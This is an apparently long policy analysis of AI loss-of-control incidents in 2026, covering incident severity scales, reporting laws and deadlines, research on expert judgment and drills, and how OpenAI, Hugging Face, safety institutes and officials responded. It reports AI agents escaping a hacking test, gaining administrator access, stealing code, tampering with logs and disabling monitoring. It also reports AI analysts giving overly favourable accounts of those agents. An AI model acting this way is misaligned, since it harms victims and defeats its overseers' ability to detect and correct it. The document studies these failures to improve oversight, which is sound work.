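An incident's severity also depends on whether the scale measures harm or loss of control. The Hugging Face attack did modest harm. Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The loss of control was serious, however, because hundreds of agents acted together for days and gained administrative access to another company's machines. The visa applications caused even less harm, but a model had left its test and used a live government system. A scale of harm suits courts and insurers, who act after an incident. People who must decide during a crisis need a scale of control, because by the time the harm is clear it may be too late to prevent it.

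*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report from the policy research institute RAND, divides the response to such emergencies into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. A scale of control would help most with escalation, where someone who has noticed a problem must persuade someone else to act. At OpenAI, detection worked on 27 June, but the response failed at escalation.

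Nuclear regulators have shared a seven-level scale for incidents and accidents since 1990. It lets an official in one country grasp the rough severity of an event in another without reading a technical report. But ratings made early in an emergency can be wrong. Japanese regulators rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 in March 2011, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident. An AI scale should likewise allow provisional ratings that a developer can raise without admitting a mistake.

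### Capability measures and internal models

Outsiders need to know how capable agents are to judge what those agents might do next. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured in human working time, but the strongest models have reached the ceiling of its tests. Two models at the ceiling may get similar results but differ greatly in what they could do during an escape.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use perplexity as a common measure and agree on limits they would not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity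 of 8. Unlike a score on a set of tasks, perplexity has no obvious ceiling. Companies would have to use the same text and account for differences in how they divide it into tokens.

The Hugging Face attack suggests a more serious limitation of perplexity as a measure. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The two models might have similar perplexity scores. Officials could still use perplexity to limit raw capability, but they would also need to know how a company had trained a model to behave.

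That research model also shows why outsiders' information is out of date. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it, so a government review of models before release would not have covered it. A safety institute that knows only a company's released models may receive a warning without knowing what kind of agents are involved.

The developer's own information may also be incomplete. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) cites Bonta as saying that OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do this, a log with no alerts is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

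### Who must report, to whom and how soon

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, sets the longest ordinary deadline for reporting incidents among the main rules. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter one. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days.

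There is also a federal proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act. AllMind's *US lawmaker introduces bill to require AI companies to report critical incidents* describes it as a Republican lawmaker's draft that would cover security breaches, dangerous capabilities and models' attempts to evade human oversight.

| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts when | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer discovers the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |
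| RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer learns that its model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (draft) | 7 days | Not settled | The Commerce Department, which would tell Congress of the worst cases within 48 hours |

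None of these rules clearly applied to all three incidents. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and lawyers could dispute whether the tampering with logs showed such a risk. LawAI thinks state laws may be ill-equipped for events like this attack.

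LawAI also finds important limits in the EU rules and wants regulators to interpret the rules in light of their purpose, so that similar incidents are reported. One limit is that the Act covers models on the European market, while OpenAI's research model was never released outside the company. OpenAI might therefore have had to report only GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the incident.

### The deadlines against the delays

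The table below helps assess whether the deadlines would have been short enough if they had applied. It counts them from the day each developer knew that its agents were responsible and, for Hugging Face, also from the alert of 27 June.

| Deadline | Hugging Face, from 20 July | Hugging Face, from 27 June | Medicare portal | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 23 July | 30 June | Missed | Missed |
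| 5 days | 25 July | 2 July | Missed | Missed |
| 7 days | 27 July | 4 July | Missed | Missed |
| 15 days | 4 August | 12 July | Met only if OpenAI knew no earlier than 26 August | Met only if Anthropic knew no earlier than 23 September |

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, before any of the deadlines counted from 20 July. By then the attack had been over for eight days. If the deadlines had been counted from 27 June, the three shorter ones would have passed before the attack began, and the 15-day one would have fallen during it. A timely report might have led someone outside the on-call team to ask why the test was still running.

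When a reporting deadline starts therefore matters more than how long it is. Even if OpenAI had told Australia about the Medicare breach as soon as it knew, the government would have heard at least 44 days after the event. A shorter deadline would not have reduced that delay. It could even make things worse if a company puts off deciding that something is an incident because the decision starts the deadline.

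An earlier start would give officials more reports to read, and most would be about harmless events, because hacking tests set off many alerts. If a developer has 100 alerts like that of 27 June in a year and one leads to an attack, officials would receive 99 reports about harmless events and might stop reading them carefully. A near-miss rule could reduce the number of reports by covering only alerts in which an agent has crossed a boundary it was supposed to respect. The rule would still have covered the alert of 27 June, since the staff knew the agents were using Artifactory to move around the network.

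It also matters who receives a report. A report to California's Office of Emergency Services about the Medicare breach would not have reached Canberra unless somebody forwarded it. LawAI points out that the EU AI Act allows European regulators to share such information with American ones, but sharing is optional and takes time. Hugging Face needed a call from OpenAI far more than a report to a government office.

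All of these deadlines, except possibly the 24-hour one, are far too slow for a crisis. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one machine to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so even a report within 24 hours could have arrived too late. The laws will help officials learn from incidents and hold companies responsible, but the people handling an incident need direct contact with each other to reach a shared understanding while it is happening.

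### The Super Intelligence Force's reporting channel

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force said in a statement that notification was a national security obligation and not optional, according to Aydogan. The statement named no penalties. MeriTalk reports that about a week later, Clayton used the same case to explain why the Force was *considering* mandatory reporting. A company's lawyer could reasonably have wondered whether the duty already existed.

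On 4 November, Michael said the Force would set out the laws and regulations that apply to AI labs "in the next week or two" (Reuters, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). At the meeting on 12 November, he described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, but the accounts of that meeting give developers no deadline or definition. In early December, the Force still had until February to finish its recommendations.

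Press accounts of the same meeting disagree about who would get the relief from liability. Shorouk News reported that it was for AI companies, but Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes it as being for companies whose reasonable defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. The difference matters because victims know what they have lost, but it is developers who know what their agents were doing. Relief for victims alone would have made it easier for Hugging Face to speak up, though it did so without that relief, and would have done little to make OpenAI speak sooner.

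The ban on Fable had already given developers a reason to fear reporting. Bonta's complaint gave them another, because it draws on what OpenAI had acknowledged and published, and asks for civil penalties and the surrender of profits. There is still a case for holding companies liable, since liability gives them more reason to prevent incidents. But the complaint does suggest treating an early warning differently from the conduct that caused the incident, so that a company cannot make its position worse by reporting an incident on the first day. Congress had also let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that exchange information about digital threats, come close to lapsing. It was due to expire in December.

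The next Congress might be more willing to legislate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs of large majorities in both chambers for mandatory incident reporting, possibly enough to override a veto, although he says this support is less clear than support for some other measures. Defining the law's terms might be harder than passing it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework that bases several provisions on "severe risk" without defining it. It notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

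Michael could avoid part of this problem by asking for two reports instead of one. The first could be a telephone call within an hour or so of a company discovering that agents have crossed a boundary. The company would say what the agents may have reached and what it is doing, without waiting to establish the cause. The second report could follow within days and go into a record that companies and agencies share. Hoefer argues that this sort of record would make AI harms easier to deal with. On 5 July, OpenAI knew enough to make the first call. If a federal office had received it, someone there would have had a reason to ring OpenAI when Hugging Face made its announcement eleven days later.

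## How people become competent to decide in a crisis, and how others can tell

A phone call on the first day of an incident helps only if the people at both ends can judge what to do. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had many of the relevant facts and still advised that the test did not need to stop. They may well have been excellent engineers, but competence means a demonstrated ability to judge and act to a known standard in the kind of situation at hand, and few people had faced one like this.

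In three paragraphs on competence, the U.S. Army says that soldiers gain it through training, education, experience in successive postings and independent study. Training should be repetitive, realistic and challenging. Commanders continually assess their subordinates, and these assessments affect how far they trust them to carry out mission orders on their own. The Army does not explain in these paragraphs how to make the assessments. They are hardest to make for rare emergencies, because commanders have seldom seen their subordinates in one.

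### Technical skill and judgment

The night engineer needs technical skill to read the logs and stop the run cleanly, and judgment to see that her instructions do not cover tonight's situation. The Army likewise requires subordinates to be competent in their own fields, and commanders to train them to use good judgment when they act on their own initiative.

Judgment about when to depart from a plan is harder to test than technical skill, because an examiner usually knows the right answer to a technical question beforehand. Suppose an engineer handles 100 alerts, two of which require stopping a run. If she never stops a run, she is right 98 times. A colleague who stops both dangerous runs and three harmless ones is right 97 times. A manager who compares only their totals will prefer the engineer who missed both emergencies. He needs to count missed emergencies and needless stops separately,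 and decide how many needless stops he would accept to avoid one miss.

In a 2020 U.S. Army monograph, Major Ryan Alexander argues that the Army should teach its leaders mission command and assess them on it at every level. He thinks many of them confuse it with good leadership in general.

### How fire commanders decide

In the 1980s, the Army paid for a study of people who make life-and-death decisions in seconds. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience. Each described a difficult fire where he had been in command. The interviewers then built a timeline of the fire and asked about each point where he could have acted differently.

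At over 80% of the 156 decision points, the commander recognized the situation as typical of a kind he knew, and so knew what to do. Fewer than 12% showed any sign that a commander had compared options. The researchers had expected commanders to narrow their choice to two options and compare them.

Klein and his colleagues called this a recognition-primed decision. The commander recognizes the type of situation, which brings one plan to mind. He then imagines carrying it out in the building in front of him. If it seems likely to work, he gives the order. If he sees a problem, he changes the plan, and if he can't fix the problem, he moves on to the next most plausible plan. This is fast because he usually needs to consider only one.

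The study relied on the commanders' memories, although most of the fires had happened within the past year. The researchers also had to infer many of the alternatives, since the commanders rarely felt they were choosing. To guard against confirmation bias, the researchers first asked each commander for evidence of having deliberately compared options. A more important limit is that the study describes how experienced commanders decide but doesn't test how often they are right.

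Later research suggests that people can sometimes pass on this kind of knowledge. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were new to the medical literature. A training programme then included these signs, so new nurses did not have to discover them through experience.

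### When to trust an expert's intuition

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he went on feeling just as sure about each new candidate.

He and Gary Klein spent several years trying to settle when each of their views was correct. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), concluded that intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold:

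- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues. A burning building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse, whereas public information gives almost no sign of what a share price will do.
- The person has had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but his skill improves his results over time. Kahneman and Klein also consider warfare regular but uncertain, which is encouraging for armies that delegate. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under conditions that can be specified.

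Expertise also tends to be patchy. An auditor may be very good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at noticing signs of fraud. He and his employer may not know where his skill ends, because he does both jobs under the same title.

People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

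### Why rare crises fail both conditions

The night engineer knows what ordinary faults look like. But if tonight's agents come from a new kind of model, a pattern that used to mean a harmless retry may now mean an attack. The logs may contain valid cues, but nobody has yet learned what they are. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding around the steel is unexpectedly damaged. The steel obeys ordinary physics, but the firefighters have had no opportunity to learn how such a building fails. A new kind of crisis therefore never meets the second condition, an opportunity to learn the cues. If the systems involved keep changing, it doesn't meet the first condition either, because the cues don't stay valid.

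Engineers get little practice at handling attacks when real ones are rare. If one alert in 100 signals a real attack and the engineer handles 50 alerts a year, she will see a real attack about once every two years. After 23 years, the average experience of Klein's firefighters, she would have seen 11 or 12. Each might involve a different generation of models, so she might not get repeated practice at the same task.

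The feedback is poor too. If she stops a run, she may never learn what the agents would have done next. If she lets it continue and hears nothing, she may conclude that she was right, although the victim might not discover the damage for months. Because 99 in 100 alerts are harmless, ignoring them all will make her increasingly confident in a bad habit.

Her director would learn very little from this confidence. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel confident when their information fits together, even if the information is poor. Three colleagues who read the same faulty display will agree, and their agreement will make them surer without adding any evidence. People also can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill or from a crude rule of thumb. Her director would learn more by asking how many cases like this she has seen and how she found out whether she was right.

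Experience still has some value in a new situation. Klein emphasizes that real experts can often recognize when a case fits no familiar pattern, as some physicians do when they abandon the obvious diagnosis and deliberately search for the correct one. An experienced engineer might therefore know that her usual response is unsafe, even if she doesn't know what to do instead. Recognizing this is a large part of the judgment that delegated authority requires. A novice is less likely to recognize it because she knows fewer patterns to compare the case with.

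In a review of 136 comparisons between formulas and expert judgment, mostly from medicine and psychology, formulas beat experts in about half, and experts clearly won in only eight. But formulas are a poor substitute for judgment in rare crises, because building a reliable one takes many similar past cases and stable conditions, which such crises do not provide.

### Practice and debriefs in place of experience

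If real emergencies are too rare to learn from, people can practise on artificial ones and discuss them afterwards. The U.S. Army has long used such discussions, which it calls after-action reviews and other professions call debriefs. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples with a total of 2,136 participating units (some were individuals and some were teams). To count as a debrief, a discussion had to:

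- make participants work things out for themselves;
- aim at improvement and avoid punishment;
- deal with a specific event;
- draw on more than one source of information.

Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. An effect of 0.67 would put the average person who debriefed ahead of about 75% of those who did not. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement, but their figure matches the rise from the 50th percentile to the 75th, not a 25% increase in performance itself. This is still a worthwhile gain from a discussion that lasted about 18 minutes.

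Debriefs with a facilitator had a much larger effect than those without (0.75 against 0.25), but only two samples had no facilitator. Many of the studies did not assign people at random. Forty of the 46 samples came from simulated tasks, and the six from real work showed a somewhat smaller effect of 0.56. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli leave to future research whether the benefits carry over to later assignments with other teams. A later analysis of 61 studies found a larger average effect, 0.79, across several measures of training.

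The evidence on simulation is more extensive, at least in medicine. In 2011, David Cook and colleagues combined 609 studies of simulation training for health workers. Compared with no training, simulation improved skills in the simulator by about 1.1 standard deviations. It improved trainees' behavior with real patients by about 0.8, and patients' outcomes, which 32 studies measured, by 0.5. Some of the learning probably doesn't carry over to real patients, although patients' health also depends on many things trainees can't control.

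The premortem is an exercise that takes only a few minutes. A team describes its plan and imagines that it has ended in disaster, and each member writes down why. Klein designed it to bring out doubts that people usually suppress once their organization has committed to a plan. It may reduce the overconfidence that comes from inexperience, though it doesn't give people experience.

### Reactor operators before and after Three Mile Island

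The nuclear power industry has had to train and license people for emergencies that most of them will never see. The US industry learned how badly this preparation could fail from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, early on 28 March 1979.

The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile, an instrument showed plenty of water in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure. The operators had learned never to let this tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

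President Carter appointed a commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* found that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause. It called their training "greatly deficient", though perhaps adequate for normal operation. The reactor's manufacturer provided part of the training, but its instructors did not know the plant's exact operating procedures. Its simulator differed from the real control panel, and nobody had programmed it to reproduce the conditions the operators faced on the morning of the accident.

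Time's *Energy*, a contemporary article on the commission's findings, reports that the operators had nevertheless scored above the national average in the government's licensing tests, but that these tests did not emphasize a fundamental understanding of the reactor. The operators had met a standard that was wrong for this emergency. A former operator quoted in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* recalls that training in those days had convinced operators that a core meltdown was impossible.

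The operators at Three Mile Island might have learned from an incident eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant by the same manufacturer. A relief valve had stuck open there, and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and no fuel melted. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

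The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses operators, and the industry made large changes after the accident.

| | Before the accident | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark in the written exam | 70% | 80% |
| Simulator | Often a manufacturer's, shared by several plants | Modelled on the operators' own plant, under a 1987 rule |
| Emergency procedures | Identify the fault, then follow the steps for it | Respond to symptoms such as falling pressure, even if the fault is unknown |
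| Advice in the control room | No engineer required | A technical adviser available to each shift |
| Lessons from other plants | Passed on haphazardly | Shared through an industry institute founded in 1979 |

The change in procedures mattered particularly in unfamiliar situations, because it let operators protect the reactor core before they understood the fault. The old procedures worked only if operators had diagnosed the fault correctly, which they failed to do at Three Mile Island.

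A licence now covers a particular plant and lasts six years. Candidates must pass a written exam and an operating test, part of which takes place in a simulator. Once licensed, operators take an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years. They must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who works fewer shifts, however experienced, must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before taking charge again.

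The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies which manoeuvres operators must practise, such as responding to a loss of coolant, and how often. Plants set most of the training schedule, and crews commonly spend about one week in six in training. If half of that time is in the simulator, each operator gets roughly 170 hours of practice a year. An operator can face a greater number of serious accidents in a month of simulation than most operators face in a career.

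No American commercial reactor has melted down since then, in more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation. Safety clearly improved, but equipment, maintenance and inspection changed along with the training, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the operators.

### Does practice carry over to new situations?

Critics object that exercises teach people only the scenario they rehearsed, and the accident at Three Mile Island supports this. Operators there had practised situations in which it was sensible to keep the pressurizer from filling up. They did the same in the accident, a situation they had not practised, and this helped to destroy the core.

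Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on emergencies that every airline pilot practises, such as a stall and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded quickly and in much the same way when an emergency came in its usual training form, but they took longer and their responses varied widely when it came as a surprise. Part of what they had learned in training was when in the lesson to expect a stall.

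Some evidence also suggests that better exercises reduce the problem. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues gave two groups of ten pilots practice with control failures in a simulator. One group knew what was coming, while the other faced varied, unpredictable problems. The second group did better on a later test with a new, unexpected failure. Twenty pilots are too few to settle much, and the test still involved controlling an aircraft, so the benefit may not extend to other kinds of crisis.

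Crews in real emergencies have faced situations they had not practised, with both good and bad results. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of a US Airways flight just after take-off from New York. The airline had trained its pilots for dual engine failure only at high altitude. The captain switched on the auxiliary power unit well before the checklist called for it, which kept important systems working, and landed in the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut almost all power to the first reactor. Its cooling depended on an emergency system that nobody on the shift had operated before, and for hours people believed it was working when it was not.

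The pilots in New York had practised losing engines and had flown for thousands of hours, so the problems they faced were familiar, though the combination was new. At Fukushima, the crew lost the instruments and electricity on which their practice depended. Practice seems likely to carry over when a new crisis is made of familiar parts, and to carry over much less when the crisis removes something that was available in every exercise. Designers of exercises can therefore remove a display, a telephone line or a senior colleague without warning.

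### How many tests a superior needs

A superior will rarely see enough real crises to judge a subordinate by them. Suppose a good engineer makes the right decision 90% of the time and a mediocre one 70% of the time. After one crisis that ended well, the superior has learned almost nothing about whether the engineer is good or mediocre.

Exercises let him see more decisions. If he sets three and requires the right decision in all of them, 73% of good engineers will pass, but so will 34% of mediocre ones. If he sets ten and requires nine right decisions, 74% of good engineers will still pass, and only 15% of mediocre ones. The ten exercises have to be different from each other and new to the engineer, or the results will show only that she remembers the answers.

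An outside organization has a harder time judging whether someone is competent, because it has not watched her work. It can't rely on her confidence or her years of service, and the operators' exam scores at Three Mile Island show that it shouldn't rely on a good exam result without knowing what the exam covered. It could ask to see the exercises she has taken, and find out how recently she took them and what she got wrong. It could also give her an exercise of its own that her employer has never seen, and watch how she handles it.

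## Whether those who would decide in an AI crisis are prepared to judge

An American reactor operator cannot take charge of a shift until she passes a test that includes time in a simulator. A night engineer at an AI company needs no licence, and neither do the people she might call at a safety institute or in the White House. Their employers decide who is ready. An outsider therefore has to ask how these people trained, what feedback they have had on their decisions, and whether anyone independent checks their judgment. The events of June and July 2026 also tested some of them.

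### How staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face responded

OpenAI's on-call staff had little to compare the 27 June alert with when they advised that the hacking test did not need to stop. Their response on 5 July is better evidence of their judgment, because by then they knew someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory, the package store the agents were using.

The repair OpenAI describes was quick and sensible engineering. Responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and told Artifactory's maker about the flaw. A rebuilt server was online by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild.

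The responders fixed one vulnerability, and two days later the company restarted agents that were good at finding vulnerabilities. One repair was not enough to justify that decision. The three failed attempts showed only that some techniques no longer worked, though they may have looked like proof that the repair had succeeded.

Opinions differ on how harshly to judge this. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization. One of the outside investigators titled an essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which suggests that specialists also found the behaviour hard to foresee. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a security advisory firm, is more critical and points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance. Novelty seems a fair excuse for the advice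 of 27 June, but a weaker one for resuming the tests on 7 July, after responders had found a serious compromise.

OpenAI's staff worked fast once they understood what was happening. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. Six days later they shut down another version that they had missed, so their list of what was running had been incomplete.

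OpenAI also ran its hacking tests without an independent check it already had, though these tests needed one most. The check is an automated reviewer, included in its products, that looks for dangerous actions by agents. When OpenAI later ran it on records of the attack, the reviewer flagged many of the agents' actions. But this was the company's own test, done after the fact, and the alerts would have helped only if somebody had acted on them.

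Hugging Face's staff had less information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites the company's forensic count of roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds. Nobody could have followed those actions as they happened, and the agents stole private source code. But before OpenAI realized that its models were responsible, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, replaced at least two of the stolen credentials and told the public. All three steps were useful whoever the intruder turned out to be. The staff made reasonable decisions without a correct diagnosis, much as reactor operators now respond to falling pressure before they know the cause.

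### What companies rehearse

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are preparing mostly for the political consequences of a catastrophe. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that they expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told her they expected one within six to twelve months.

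The planners assume that Democrats would then try to shut down AI quickly and run into difficulties such as the economy's dependence on AI investment and the number of models that anyone can already download. Curi says the planning includes working through worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Companies see no chance of regulation now and want to shape the policies that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

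An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Engineers may practise stopping a run without this being reported, since Curi was writing about top executives and companies have reasons to keep security drills private. Preparing for the politics is sensible, but an executive who rehearses only the aftermath gets no practice at the decisions of the first few hours, such as whether to stop a profitable service on weak evidence.

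OpenAI's plan to settle who may pause or end a run suggests that its earlier exercises had left that question open. A realistic exercise would probably have exposed the problem within minutes, because somebody would have asked who was allowed to stop the run.

A spokesperson who mentions an "exercise" could mean anything from an informal conversation to an unannounced overnight drill. A company could publish more useful facts without revealing its defences, such as how many on-call staff took part in a drill this year and how long they took to stop a run that they didn't know was part of the exercise. An outside examiner should set at least some of the drills, because a company that writes its own is likely to rehearse the failures it has already thought of.

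### What outsiders could establish in six days

The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research were the main independent check on what OpenAI's agents did in July. All three specialize in this kind of risk, but the amount of material made their work difficult. About 1,200 agents used the message board. If each investigator had read for eight hours on all six days at OpenAI, they would have had 144 hours in total. At half an hour per agent, which is probably optimistic, that would have been enough to read the records of 288 agents, or just under a quarter.

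The investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents instead. Readers discussed the consequences under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong. According to the report, as these readers quote it, the investigators used about $400,000 of computation, paid for by OpenAI, mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack.

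The AI analysts sometimes described the agents they reviewed too favorably. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocuous label. The AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved. The investigators saw no sign that either analyst was lying. They recognized that the account was misleading, which is evidence of their competence, but they could not have checked everything the analysts wrote.

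A small team can still test whether its AI analysts are generally reliable. Suppose it picks 60 summaries at random, rereads the original records and finds every summary fair. If 5% of all the summaries were misleading, the chance of this result would be less than 5% (0.95 to the power of 60 is about 0.046), so the team could be fairly confident that the true share was lower. At half an hour per summary, the check would take 30 hours. But almost 60 of the 1,200 summaries could still be misleading, and one of those could cover the most important record. In six days, the team could establish how agents usually behaved, but it could not rule out a rare and important exception.

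The investigators could not question the research model that did most of the damage, or test whether it would still have attacked under slightly different conditions, because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. One LessWrong reader complained that the investigators could answer only seven set questions, which did not include whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

Fortune gives the period they covered as 7 to 13 July, but the investigators' own web version lists the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July (Wijk and colleagues). The longer period would include the agents' activity around the alert of 27 June.

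Another reader argued that the report was not independent at all, since OpenAI could redact it and deny the investigators access next time. Others pointed out that OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and twice invited the team back when the data proved inadequate. They added that a limited outside report is better than the company's account alone. Even so, the investigators had an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR itself has since urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

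The main gap in the evidence for judging competence is that nobody outside OpenAI has published a review of how its staff made their decisions on 27 June and 5 July. Three AI researchers might not be the right people to conduct one. Reviewers would have to interview the responders before they forgot what they had believed at the time, as Klein and his colleagues did with fire commanders.

### The testers at AISI and CAISI

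Testers at the safety institutes are better placed to develop good judgment than most people in this field. A tester who judges a safeguard strong will often find out soon if she was wrong, because many outsiders start attacking it on the day of release. She can then study what they did and try again on the next model. This is close to the practice with quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein say good judgment requires.

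The testers got some of this feedback in June. Within two days of the launch, Amazon's researchers found a way past the Fable safeguards that both institutes had tested. The institutes may have missed an important weakness, or they may have missed little, if Katie Moussouris was right that the model was mostly fixing code as a defender would want. A tester can learn from such a case only if somebody settles which interpretation is right, and the government lifted the ban without publishing its technical reasoning.

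The British institute is much larger than the American one. In 2025, AISI's website listed a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, roughly a ninth as much. These figures don't measure what the institutes can do today, since models and the demand for testing have changed a great deal, but they suggest that CAISI would find it harder than AISI to test a new model and help with an emergency in the same week.

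Turnover matters more at an institute than in most offices, because much of what a tester knows is which tricks worked on earlier models. Both institutes compete for staff with companies that can pay far more. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and it has changed its name twice since then. An official who wants to rely on either institute should ask how many of the people who tested the last major model still work there, which would be more informative than the total headcount.

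Testing also differs from handling an emergency. A tester normally has weeks, an agreed model and a list of questions, but in a crisis she might have an hour, incomplete logs and a model she has never used. AISI has some experience with this problem because it helped to design crisis exercises for European officials, but that doesn't mean its own staff have practised under pressure.

### Did officials judge the June jailbreak correctly?

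In June, officials barred foreign users from Fable and Mythos 5 because of a flaw that many security professionals considered too minor to justify a ban. The absence of a known disaster doesn't show whether the officials were right, since there might have been none without the ban either.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagreed. Suppose an attack made possible by the flaw would do 500 times as much harm as a day without the models does to their users. Then a day's suspension is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attack that day by more than 1 in 500, or 0.2 percentage points. An official can be very unsure and still reasonably think the chance is higher than that.

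But the calculation depends on how much the suspension *lowered* the chance. The critics believed an attacker could switch to another model, in which case the reduction was close to zero and even one day was too long. An official replied that other models fell short of Mythos. If so, closing the hole might have been worth the suspension.

A suspension of a day or two while testers compared the models seems defensible. It is much harder to justify an 18-day worldwide restriction that came without stated reasons and also affected defenders. On the public evidence, the officials probably overestimated the danger of this flaw. Their more basic mistake was to act on a warning from Amazon's chief executive without visibly asking their own specialists whether it was sound.

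Few of the officials now in charge could have assessed the flaw themselves. Of the Super Intelligence Force's leaders, Jay Clayton and Andrew Ferguson are lawyers, Emil Michael was an Uber executive and Scott Kupor was a venture investor. They know a good deal about enforcement and how technology companies behave, but none made his career in AI research or in responding to computer intrusions. They therefore depend on others to explain the evidence.

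### RAND's games

The most detailed evidence of how officials might think in an AI crisis comes from RAND, which runs two-hour "Day After" games about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of games in the hundreds, but RAND's detailed reports cover fewer.

| Scenario | Games | Dates | The crisis |
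|---|---|---|---|
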